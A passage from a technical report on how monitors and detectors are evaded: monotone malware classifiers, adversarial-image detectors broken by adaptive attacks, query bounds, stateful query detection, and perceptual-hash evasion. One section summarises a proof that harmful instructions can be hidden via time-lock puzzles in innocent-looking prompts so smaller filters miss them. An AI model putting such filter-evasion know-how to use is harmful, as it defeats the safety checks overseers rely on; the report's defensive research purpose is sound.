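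Constraining only part of a network to non-negative weights may not be enough. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which describes a malware detector built on graphs of a program's function calls, reports that the detector fully resisted added code only when both of its main parts had non-negative weights.

### Features that an attacker can only increase

The proof assumes that adding content to a file never reduces a feature, but many common features don't satisfy this assumption. For example, the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value falls when someone adds other bytes.

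Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a monotone classifier is robust if its features are also monotone with respect to the changes an attacker can make. They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitable features. The converse is of limited help in finding a good detector, because a detector's own verdict counts as a suitable feature if no permitted change can turn it from "malicious" to "benign".

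In their experiments, the robustness of monotone decision trees depended heavily on the features used. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs and counted a detector as robust on a program if every attack failed. With a standard set of several thousand features, monotone trees were robust on 73.5% of the programs, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees. With 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to reduce, monotone trees were robust on every program, but their AUC was only 0.76, compared with 0.92 for ordinary trees on the same features.

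An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, did nearly as well on those 40 features. It was robust on 98.5% of the programs and had an AUC of 0.95, and Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best compromise. But it has no guarantee of robustness, and each attack had only a minute to succeed, so an attacker with more time might do better.

Fleshman and colleagues tested ordinary and non-negative versions of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, against a white-box attacker who could only add content. The attacker disguised 95.4% of malicious files from the ordinary network and 0.6% from the non-negative one, although in theory the second figure should have been zero. The network filled the unused space after short files with a padding symbol, and it had learned to count that symbol as slight evidence of malware because malicious files tended to be smaller.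 Adding content displaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest making the padding symbol carry no information, but *Mal2GCN* cites later studies in which adding content also evaded the non-negative network.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose features based on which changes an attacker could make with little effort. Malware can easily open extra files, but may stop working if it no longer opens the files it needs. They used features such as "opened at least 32 files" and dropped those that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept all or part of eight of the thirteen feature categories.

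A monotone classifier can sometimes use evidence of innocence, such as a digital signature. Anyone can remove a signature from a program, but Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors couldn't get one from a trusted company like Microsoft. They defined the feature as the absence of a trusted signature, so an attacker could only increase its value.

Attackers can get some kinds of trusted signature. Microsoft's 2019 account of its antivirus models describes several malware families that carried valid certificates, often because the attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses. Incer and colleagues used a stricter test, accepting only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their training data. That test still depends on the signers keeping their signing keys safe. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates altogether.

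### The cost in accuracy

Both 2018 papers measured how much performance their classifiers lost when nobody was trying to evade them.

| Task and study | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, decision trees (Incer and colleagues) | Recall at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Windows malware, MalConv (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Windows malware, short byte sequences (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
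| Spam, 2006 collection (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 collection (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Incer and colleagues used a collection of over a million programs. Their figures in the table come from tests on files scanned after the training data, as they would be for a deployed product. Their monotone classifier also had fewer features than the ordinary one, so the loss of 13 percentage points includes the effect of dropping unsafe features.

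The monotone filter's loss of accuracy looks tolerable for malware and much worse for spam. Its precision and recall on the 2006 collection imply that it would block roughly 15% of legitimate email, which few people would accept. But adding seven words was enough to get every blocked message past the ordinary filter, and no number of added words would have worked against the monotone one.

A designer can avoid most of the loss in detection by running both kinds of classifier and flagging a file if either one does. Incer and colleagues built such a combination, which caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotone half contributed 56 percentage points, and an attacker could not hide that malware with any of the easy changes the researchers had considered. The other 17 points depended on the ordinary classifier and would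 be lost under attack. The guaranteed part is 56% rather than 62% because false positives from both halves count toward the same limit.

Microsoft read this paper and deployed its first monotone models in late 2018. In 2019, it reported running three of them alongside its ordinary classifiers. The monotone models detected less malware overall, but one of them blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft also says monotone models are key to preventing the kind of attack that worked on Cylance.

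The 200,000 figure is good evidence that the models are useful, although Microsoft doesn't give their false-positive rate. The guarantee extends to the whole product if any monotone model can trigger a block by itself. If the product instead adds or averages scores, an attacker could lower the combined score by fooling the ordinary classifiers. Microsoft says only that it uses "stacked classifier ensembles", in which another model learns how to combine the scores.

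The same approach could help with the intrusion detectors described earlier. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies it to logs of what a program does as it runs, so that additional activity can only make the program look more suspicious. This would stop an intruder from hiding an attack among ordinary events. The likely drawback is that a harmless program's score can never fall either, so it could eventually cross the threshold if the program runs for weeks.

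### Malware detection in 2025 and 2026

Most malware detectors are still easy to evade for someone who knows how they work. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and compared their accuracy, speed, ageing and resistance to attacks that ranged from changing a few bytes to inserting megabytes. Detectors that used expert-designed features generally resisted attacks better than deep networks that read raw bytes. Many of these networks were accurate at first but failed after minimal changes.

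Training a detector on examples of attacks helps mainly against similar attacks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested two attacks on a Windows detector that adapts as malware changes. Defences trained against one attack gave no protection against the other.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) provide the most direct test of monotone models against current alternatives in *More Is Never Less*. They used about 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, trained detectors on the first year and updated them every month. A white-box attacker who could only add harmless code disguised at least 95.7% of the malware caught by all but one of the ordinary detectors from earlier work, and 64.4% of the malware caught by the remaining one. The attacker never succeeded against a fully monotone detector. Constraining only the last layer of a neural network sharply reduced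 accuracy, and the attack still succeeded every time.

Their own detector, MalSets, reduces the cost of being monotone by changing how it combines evidence. It converts each feature s of an app into an embedding, and a neural network φ turns that into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions j, the detector keeps only the highest number that any feature produced, and then takes a weighted sum:

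rⱼ = max φⱼ(s) over all features s in the app, and score = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ + b, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall. Only the final weights need to be non-negative, so φ can be trained without that constraint. Embeddings also let the detector use features that it never saw in training. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features were new, and a detector with a fixed list of features ignores them.

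MalSets reached an F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the same design without the monotone constraint and 23.9% for an earlier monotone method. F1 combines precision and recall, and the scores are comparable because all the detectors were tested on the same apps. Without any attack, MalSets outperformed ten of the twelve earlier detectors, some only narrowly. All of these scores are low, so even the best detector in the study was not reliable.

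The study also tested retraining, the remedy that Lowd and Meek recommended, with mixed results. When the monthly updates included disguised malware, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26% against the best of the earlier detectors but stayed at 100% against an older linear detector.

None of these guarantees helps with malware that a classifier already misses, which was 38% of the total for Incer and colleagues. They also don't cover attackers who remove or disguise harmful features. A spammer can misspell a suspicious word, and a malware author can pack a program, which hides its contents until it runs. Gimenez and colleagues describe replacing one system function with an equivalent one, which reduces one feature while increasing another. A detector can count the two functions together, but only if its designer knows, or learns from examples, that they are interchangeable.

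Herzog and colleagues let their attacker only add features, and they call removing harmful ones an open problem. Fleshman and colleagues argue that forcing attackers to remove or rewrite things is worthwhile in itself because it makes more work for them. That is probably true for someone who buys malware and can't change its source code. It is less clear for malware writers, and neither study measured how much extra work they would have to do.

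## Detectors of altered images, and what has been proved about detection

Monotone malware detectors work against attackers who can only add features. Images offer no such one-way restriction, because an attacker can make any pixel slightly lighter or darker. Small changes of this kind can make a neural network mislabel a photograph that looks unchanged to a person. The result is called an adversarial example. If a classifier C labels a natural image x correctly, an adversarial example is an image x′ with

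d(x, x′) ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ C(x),

where d measures the size of the change and ε is a small limit. Researchers mostly use two measures. One is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The other is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 8/255 means that no pixel moves by more than 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The limit takes the place of the requirement that an attack stay harmful, since a small enough change leaves the subject of the picture the same and makes any new label a mistake.

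By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make classifiers label altered images correctly. Several groups tried what looked like an easier task, which was to leave the classifier unchanged and add a monitor to reject altered images. They hoped these images would be statistically unusual even when they looked normal to people.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these monitors from seven papers. They used MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They first tested an attacker who didn't know a detector was present, then gave the attacker white-box access. The table gives the main results.

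| Type of detector | Attacker unaware of it | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Second network trained on natural and altered images (two detectors) | Caught 98% or more on digits; on photographs, 70% recall cost 40% false positives | Always succeeded, with about 10% more distortion on digits |
| Second network reading the classifier's inner layers | 81% recall at 28% false positives on photographs | Succeeded with 34% more distortion, still invisible |
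| Principal component analysis (three detectors) | One worked on digits but not photographs; another had 62% recall at 37% false positives on digits | No better than an ordinary network |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 photographs | Not needed |
| Density of similar training images | Worked on digits but not photographs | Succeeded on digits with 86% more distortion, which people might notice |
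| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Succeeded 98% of the time, with five times the distortion on photographs, still invisible |
| Blurring the image first | Stopped 80% of the weakest attacks on digits | Succeeded with no extra distortion |

One of the failed detectors used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the training images to those that hardly vary. Altered digits put unusual weight on the last patterns, which looked like a general sign of tampering. Carlini and Wagner traced the unusual weight to the MNIST dataset. Its digits sit in the middle of an empty frame, so the border pixels of a natural image are almost always exactly zero, and the usual attacks happened to change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10,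 whose photographs have no such border.

The density detector compares an image with training images that have the same label, using the numbers φ(x) that the network computes just before its final answer. Its measure of how typical an image looks is

K(x) = average of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(a)‖² / σ²) over training images a with that label,

where σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. The detector flags x if K(x) is too low. On CIFAR-10, the altered image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time. An attack that pushes an image firmly into the wrong class can easily make it look like a good example of that class, so there was nothing unusual for the detector to find.

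The most successful detector ran the network about 30 times with different parts randomly switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work. The detector still caught 60% of the images altered by their first white-box attack, but a revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. A designer who had tried only the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

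Hiding the detectors' parameters made little difference. In a no-box test, the attacker trained a stand-in on one half of the training data while the defender used the other half. Against one of the second networks, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with 4% more distortion than it needed without a detector.

### Designers who tested their own defences

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some evaluation against adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including detectors and classifiers, and got around all of them. The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting the attack to their own.

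One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's scores for each class shift. Its designers assumed that altered images would be less stable under noise than natural ones, and reported catching 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged unaltered images. Standard attacks leave an image either unusually sensitive to noise or labelled with unusually high confidence, and the detector had detected these side effects. An attacker who knew about the detector could avoid both.

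A version of the same detector that combined ten kinds of noise caught 10% of the images altered by an early form of the attack, while the version with one kind caught 17%. Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm, so the designers had to make every test more lenient to keep the overall false-positive rate fixed. Adding checks can therefore weaken a monitor if an attacker can pass all of them at once.

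Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on every defence. They also said some of the ideas behind the defences might still have merit. Most of the designers accepted the results, and the rest did not reply. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, some of whom had worked on these earlier studies, found much the same pattern in language-model defences.

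### Adversarial training

One defence against adversarial examples has held up under repeated testing. Adversarial training teaches the classifier on altered images with their correct labels, and generates new ones throughout training to target the classifier's current weaknesses. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ; x′, y) ],

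where y is the correct label and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner maximum is the worst altered version of each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the classifier to cope with it.

Even so, accuracy under attack remains far below ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of publicly available robust classifiers on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network with 88 million parameters labelled 79.1% of the unaltered images correctly, but only 53.1% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. Another scored 75.0% and 53.6%. The comparison included more robust models. These two results are respectable for that limit, but both classifiers still failed on almost half of the images after changes that most people wouldn't notice.

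Those figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AutoAttack's creators used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found that, for most of them, the reported accuracy under attack was over 10 percentage points too high.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of these for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. Similarly, training the malware detectors described earlier on one attack gave them no protection against another.

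Combining adversarial training with another defence can weaken protection. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study used a network whose output jumped erratically as the image changed, to hinder attacks that follow the output's slope. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training, but the actual figure was 0.16%.

### From a detector to a classifier

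Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. This gives a way to judge claims that a detector catches nearly all altered images, since classifiers still fail on many of them after years of work.

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on a natural image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A classifier that cannot reject images is robust at ε/2 only if it correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

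The new classifier handles an incoming image z, which may or may not have been altered, as follows:

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, the classifier gives the same label.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and gives that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, and an attacker has changed x into z by moving it at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z is well within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search might find some other image w first. But w is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so

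d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted w, so its label for w is correct too. The classifier therefore labels z correctly in every case. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moved x by up to ε and the detector accepted the result with the wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of the altered one would have that wrong label, including the midpoint between it and x. The midpoint is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust at ε/2. The detector rejects some unaltered images, and its accuracy on unaltered images is only as high as the classifier's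 accuracy under attack.

### Checking published claims

Step 2 would usually take far too long, because it searches a huge number of images for one that a neural network accepts. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. If extra computation alone doesn't produce robust classifiers, a detector that implies a slow but exceptionally robust classifier should be as surprising as one that implies a fast classifier with the same robustness.

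He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported error rates separately, he used the bound

accuracy under attack ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + missed attacks + ordinary classification errors).

One CIFAR-10 detector had 20% false positives, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors, which implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much better than the best available, though none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

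The same detector's results on MNIST were even less plausible. Its designers reported that it missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks at a distance of 8.9, which is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector could identify the replacement as an attack.

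The comparison has to use up-to-date classifiers. One ImageNet detector's results implied 76% accuracy at 5/255, where Tramèr measured 30% for a robust classifier. Classifiers in the 2026 measurements reached 53% at 4/255, which narrows the gap considerably, though 76% at 5/255 would still be remarkable.

A useless detector can also pass the test. One of the two that passed was the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0%. It passed because its reported results implied 66% accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% that the best classifier achieved. The test can identify claims that are too good to be true, but it can miss false claims that are more modest.

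### What the reduction leaves open

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, and it allows for detectors that can cope with changes twice as large as a classifier can. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for each image, closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255. That detector was fast enough to use, so the factor of two doesn't always come with an impractical amount of computation.

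The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality used above, and it applies only to attacks within a fixed distance of a natural input. Tramèr notes that this leaves out stickers placed in a scene, whose size people usually measure by the area they cover. The theorem is also less applicable to most other monitors in this report, because a spammer who rewrites a message or a malware author who adds megabytes of harmless code need not stay close to any natural input.

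The theorem also defines robustness by whether an evasive image exists, regardless of how hard it is to find. A detector could therefore fail the definition and still stop attackers who can't see its parameters and can make only a few queries. The no-box results for the ten detectors suggest that these restrictions give weak protection when the attacker can train a good substitute for the detector. When the attacker can't, the number of queries matters more.

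### How many queries an attacker needs

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) shows how this number grows with the number of features. It extends Lowd and Meek's theory for linear filters to any classifier whose flagged region or benign region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Such classifiers include linear spam filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere, but generally not neural networks.

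The attacker has an ideal input that the monitor flags, and wants a passing input that differs from it as little as possible. Let m be the smallest difference between the ideal input and any input that passes. The attacker aims for a difference of at most (1 + δ)m, where δ is the tolerance, and learns from each query only whether the monitor flagged it. D is the number of features, and L is the number of steps a binary search would take to find m to the required precision.

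| Convex region | Measure of difference | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Sum of the changes to all features | At most on the order of L + D√L |
| Benign | Sum of the changes to all features | At most on the order of D⁵, ignoring logarithms |
| Flagged | Euclidean distance | At least α^((D−2)/2), with α = (1 + δ)² / ((1 + δ)² − 1) |

The first two rows are polynomial in D, so adding features doesn't protect the monitor for long. The third grows exponentially. Suppose there are 100 features, and the attacker will accept twice the smallest difference (δ = 1) and initially knows m to within a factor of 1,000. If the attacker measures difference as the sum of the changes, a simple version of the method needs at most 800 queries. With Euclidean distance, α is 4/3 and the worst case requires at least (4/3)⁴⁹ queries, or about 1.3 million. With 1,000 features, the upper bound for the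 sum is 8,000 queries and the lower bound for Euclidean distance is roughly 10⁶².

In the third case, the bound protects defenders only against attackers who insist on a nearly minimal change. With Euclidean distance, an attacker who accepts slightly more than √D times the minimum change again needs only polynomially many queries. For 100 features, that is about ten times the minimum. Whether the attack still works after a change that large depends on the attack, which the theorem does not cover.

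The upper bounds assume conditions that favor the attacker, who can query any combination of feature values, knows exactly which features the monitor uses, and gets a reliable answer each time from a monitor that never changes. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to send actual emails, and that writing an email with a chosen set of feature values is generally difficult. The attacker in the theory also makes no attempt to hide, and hundreds of variations on one flagged message would look suspicious to anyone keeping track.

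### Watching the series of queries

A monitor that remembers past queries can look for this pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the process of creating an adversarial example instead of the finished image. The detector turns each query into an embedding, keeps a store of recent ones, and flags a new query x if

(average of ‖e(x) − e(b)‖ over the k stored queries b nearest to x) ≤ r,

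where e(x) is the embedding and r sets how close counts as suspicious. Because the detector averages over k queries (50 in the experiments), one near-copy isn't enough to trigger it. It works like a blocklist that the monitor builds from a user's own recent activity. None of the ten detectors from 2017 had this information, and a single image that looks perfectly natural can still be suspicious as the latest in a long run of near-copies.

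A related design counts how many of an account's queries fall near the classifier's decision boundary. It treats a query as near the boundary if the two most likely labels have almost equal probabilities. Many attacks send a large share of their queries near the boundary, while ordinary photographs should fall there less often.

A looser similarity threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical but harmless. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that designers had mostly chosen the embedding and threshold by hand. They proved upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of embeddings and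 related those limits to the false-positive rate.

Later tests showed that attackers can evade these detectors. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, a paper from a leading security conference in 2023, concludes that such defenses do not yet withstand black-box attacks. The 2026 paper on soft labels also reports that known attacks bypass Blacklight, one of the detectors based on similarity. These detectors count a series of queries as benign when the queries have dissimilar embeddings, and an attacker can aim for that benign region like any other.

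Query monitoring also does nothing about an attacker with a good stand-in model, who can prepare the attack privately and send a single image. The 2019 proposal acknowledged this and relied on a separate defence to stop attacks built on stand-ins from working on the real model. Query monitoring is hard to justify as the only protection, but it is probably still worthwhile for a service that can act on warnings, since it forces attackers who do rely on queries to disguise their search as well as the final input.

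### A prompt filter that is weaker than its model

The limits so far concern how well a monitor is built or how much it remembers. Computing power may be another. Companies often screen the prompts sent to a language model with a much smaller model, because a filter as large as the main model would be slow and expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models no such small filter can work.

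The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. Someone can create a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps that nobody can speed up by using more computers in parallel. In the standard version, the solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes. A solver has to start with r and square it t times in a row. The creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

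Ball and colleagues use a puzzle to lock a harmful instruction inside a prompt. Ordinary writing involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and they use these choices to encode the locked instruction, so the prompt reads like an innocent one. A specially constructed model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter could not distinguish the prompt from an innocent one without solving the puzzle or breaking the cryptography.

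The precise theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a way of generating harmful prompts for it such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model takes t steps and the filter takes at most tᶜ, for some constant c below 1. If t were 10¹⁵, the filter would have about one thirty-second of the model's steps with c = 0.9, and about one thirty-millionth with c = 0.5. Since the theorem describes what happens as t grows, it doesn't show whether any particular commercial filter is too small.

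The theorem's most important limitation is that it applies to only some models. The 2025 paper concedes that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way, because its designers built it to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. The version published at a conference the following year, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), replies that an outside body may have to filter a model without seeing its internals, so its filter should work for every possible model. This argument is reasonable for a regulator that doesn't trust a developer. It is less persuasive for a company that filters prompts to its own model, because the company only has to worry about what that model can decode.

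They also prove a result about filters that check a model's answers. It holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but it assumes harm that takes far more computation to recognise than the filter has available. An example might be a business plan whose bad effects appear only once someone carries it out. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a filter to miss plainly written instructions for a weapon, even if the prompt that produced them looked innocent.

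Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That goes well beyond what they proved, since a worst case for specially constructed models is weak evidence of how much protection a given level of spending provides for an ordinary model. They have better support for their narrower recommendation that whoever monitors a model should have access to its internals. A model that unlocks a hidden instruction has to represent it in its internal states, and a monitor that reads those states might find the instruction without solving the puzzle itself.

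## Perceptual hashes that match images against a list of known illegal material

Online platforms often need only to recognise new copies of pictures already known to be illegal, especially images of child sexual abuse, whereas the image detectors described above had to notice tampering in pictures they had never seen. A cryptographic hash, which turns a file into a short code, can find exact copies. But the code changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it would miss a copy that a messaging app had compressed. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which change little or not at all after such edits.

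### How the matching works

The best-known perceptual hashes are Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) describes how PDQ and NeuralHash work. PDQ converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels and represents the result as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It keeps a 16 × 16 block of weights for the broad patterns, which matter most to human perception. Weights above the block's median become 1s and the rest become 0s, giving a 256-bit hash.

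NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into an embedding of 128 numbers. It then checks which side of 96 fixed planes the embedding lies on, giving one bit per plane. The network learned to give similar embeddings to pictures that look alike, not to recognise abuse.

To compare two hashes of this kind, a monitor counts the bits that differ, which is called the Hamming distance d. If h(x) is the hash of an uploaded picture x, the monitor flags x when

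min d(h(x), h(b)) ≤ T over all listed pictures b.

T is the largest distance that counts as a match, so raising T makes the monitor stricter, as lowering the threshold t did in the earlier examples. As with any blocklist, everything else counts as benign. Here that means any picture further than T from every listed image, including illegal pictures that nobody has listed yet.

The table shows invented 16-bit hashes for one listed picture and four others.

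| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Listed picture | 1011 0010 1100 0110 | – |
| Compressed copy | 1011 0000 1100 0110 | 1 |
| Resized and brightened copy | 1010 0010 0100 0100 | 3 |
| Copy altered to escape matching | 1111 0110 1110 1110 | 4 |
| Unrelated picture | 0001 1111 1001 0111 | 8 |

The operator needs T = 3 to catch both ordinary copies, so an attacker has to change only one more bit than ordinary editing does. Setting T = 4 would catch this attacker too, but it would also flag more harmless pictures. Of the 65,536 possible codes, 697 lie within three bits of the listed one and 2,517 lie within four. If harmless pictures had random codes, 1.1% would match at T = 3 and 3.8% at T = 4. With 100 random codes on the list, those figures would be about 66% and 98%. Real hashes are longer to make accidental matches rarer, but the same trade-off applies.

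### Apple's NeuralHash

Platforms normally compute perceptual hashes on their own servers. End-to-end encryption makes this impossible because the servers can't read the images. Client-side scanning computes the hashes on the user's device, where the images are still readable.

In August 2021, Apple announced a version of this for photos that users upload to iCloud. The device would hash each photo and compare it with an encrypted list from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other child protection agencies. Apple could decrypt the matching photos only after an account reached a set number of matches. This threshold was meant to make it very unlikely that Apple would flag an innocent user by accident.

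The hash function had to be on the device, where anyone could study it. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network and its 96 planes from a Mac. Soon after the announcement, anonymous researchers had produced harmless pictures with NeuralHash codes of their choosing. Other critics worried more about the list, since whoever controlled it could later add political material. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to the dated links in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025).

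### How often altered copies escape

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, ran the largest of these evasion tests. They used five hashes, including PDQ but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash, and put 100,000 ordinary photographs on a stand-in list. They then tried to alter 1,000 of them so that each would escape matching but look much the same, and repeated the experiment ten times. The attacker had black-box access and could see the hash of any picture. More than 99.9% of the photographs escaped at all four thresholds tested for each hash. The only failure was one photograph under one of the simpler hashes.

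With a wider matching threshold, photographs needed larger changes to avoid a match, but most of these changes were still hard to see. At PDQ's widest threshold, 73% of photographs could avoid a match with changes the study classed as imperceptible. For the other four hashes, the figure was 84% to 100%.

The researchers also estimated how many harmless pictures each threshold would flag on WhatsApp, whose users were sharing 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. The table gives their estimates for PDQ, with the percentages worked out from the daily total.

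| Differing bits allowed, out of 256 | False flags a day | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 million | 0.1% |
| 70 | 7 million | 0.2% |
| 85 | 135 million | 3% |
| 90 | 1.6 billion | 36% |

The figures in the first two rows may be too high. Four of the five hashes gave almost the same figure at their narrowest threshold, and PDQ's figure barely rose between thresholds of 30 and 70 bits. One explanation is that the photograph collection contained some near-duplicates, although the study assumed it had none. In a separate test on 157 distinct photographs, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, in *Squint Hard Enough*, found no two whose PDQ hashes differed by fewer than about 90 bits. The steep rise in the last two rows is harder to explain this way, and it is the part that matters to anyone hoping to stop evasion by widening the match threshold.

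For one of the five hashes, Jain and colleagues could prove how large a change evasion requires. This hash keeps the wave weights as real numbers and measures Euclidean distance between them. Its central step multiplies the shrunken picture by a matrix A that never lengthens a vector, so for any change δ,

‖A(x + δ) − Ax‖ = ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

An attacker must therefore change the shrunken picture by more than T to move the hash by more than T. This guarantee holds against any attacker, but it is weak. At the widest threshold tested, T = 1.6, the required change averages only 0.05 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The same threshold would falsely flag an estimated 665 million WhatsApp images a day.

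A learned hash was no harder to evade. Wong, Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London (2022) tested the model that won Facebook's 2021 contest for recognising copied images, and all 100 photographs they tried evaded it. They set the thresholds to give false-positive rates of 1%, 10% and 20% against a list of a million images. Even the 1% threshold would falsely flag about 45 million WhatsApp images a day.

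Struppek and colleagues obtained similar results for NeuralHash using white-box access. They changed the hashes of all 10,000 photographs with almost invisible alterations. This test required only one of the 96 bits to change, which would not defeat a monitor that tolerates small differences. However, they also succeeded every time when they required half the bits to change, and the pictures still looked very similar to the originals. Some simple edits available in any image editor changed more than a quarter of the bits, so evading NeuralHash did not always require technical skill.

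Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) disagree. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, they found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash significantly robust, which they attribute partly to random variation in the hashes. Their result shows that some attacks work less well than others, but it doesn't invalidate the attacks that succeeded.

### False matches

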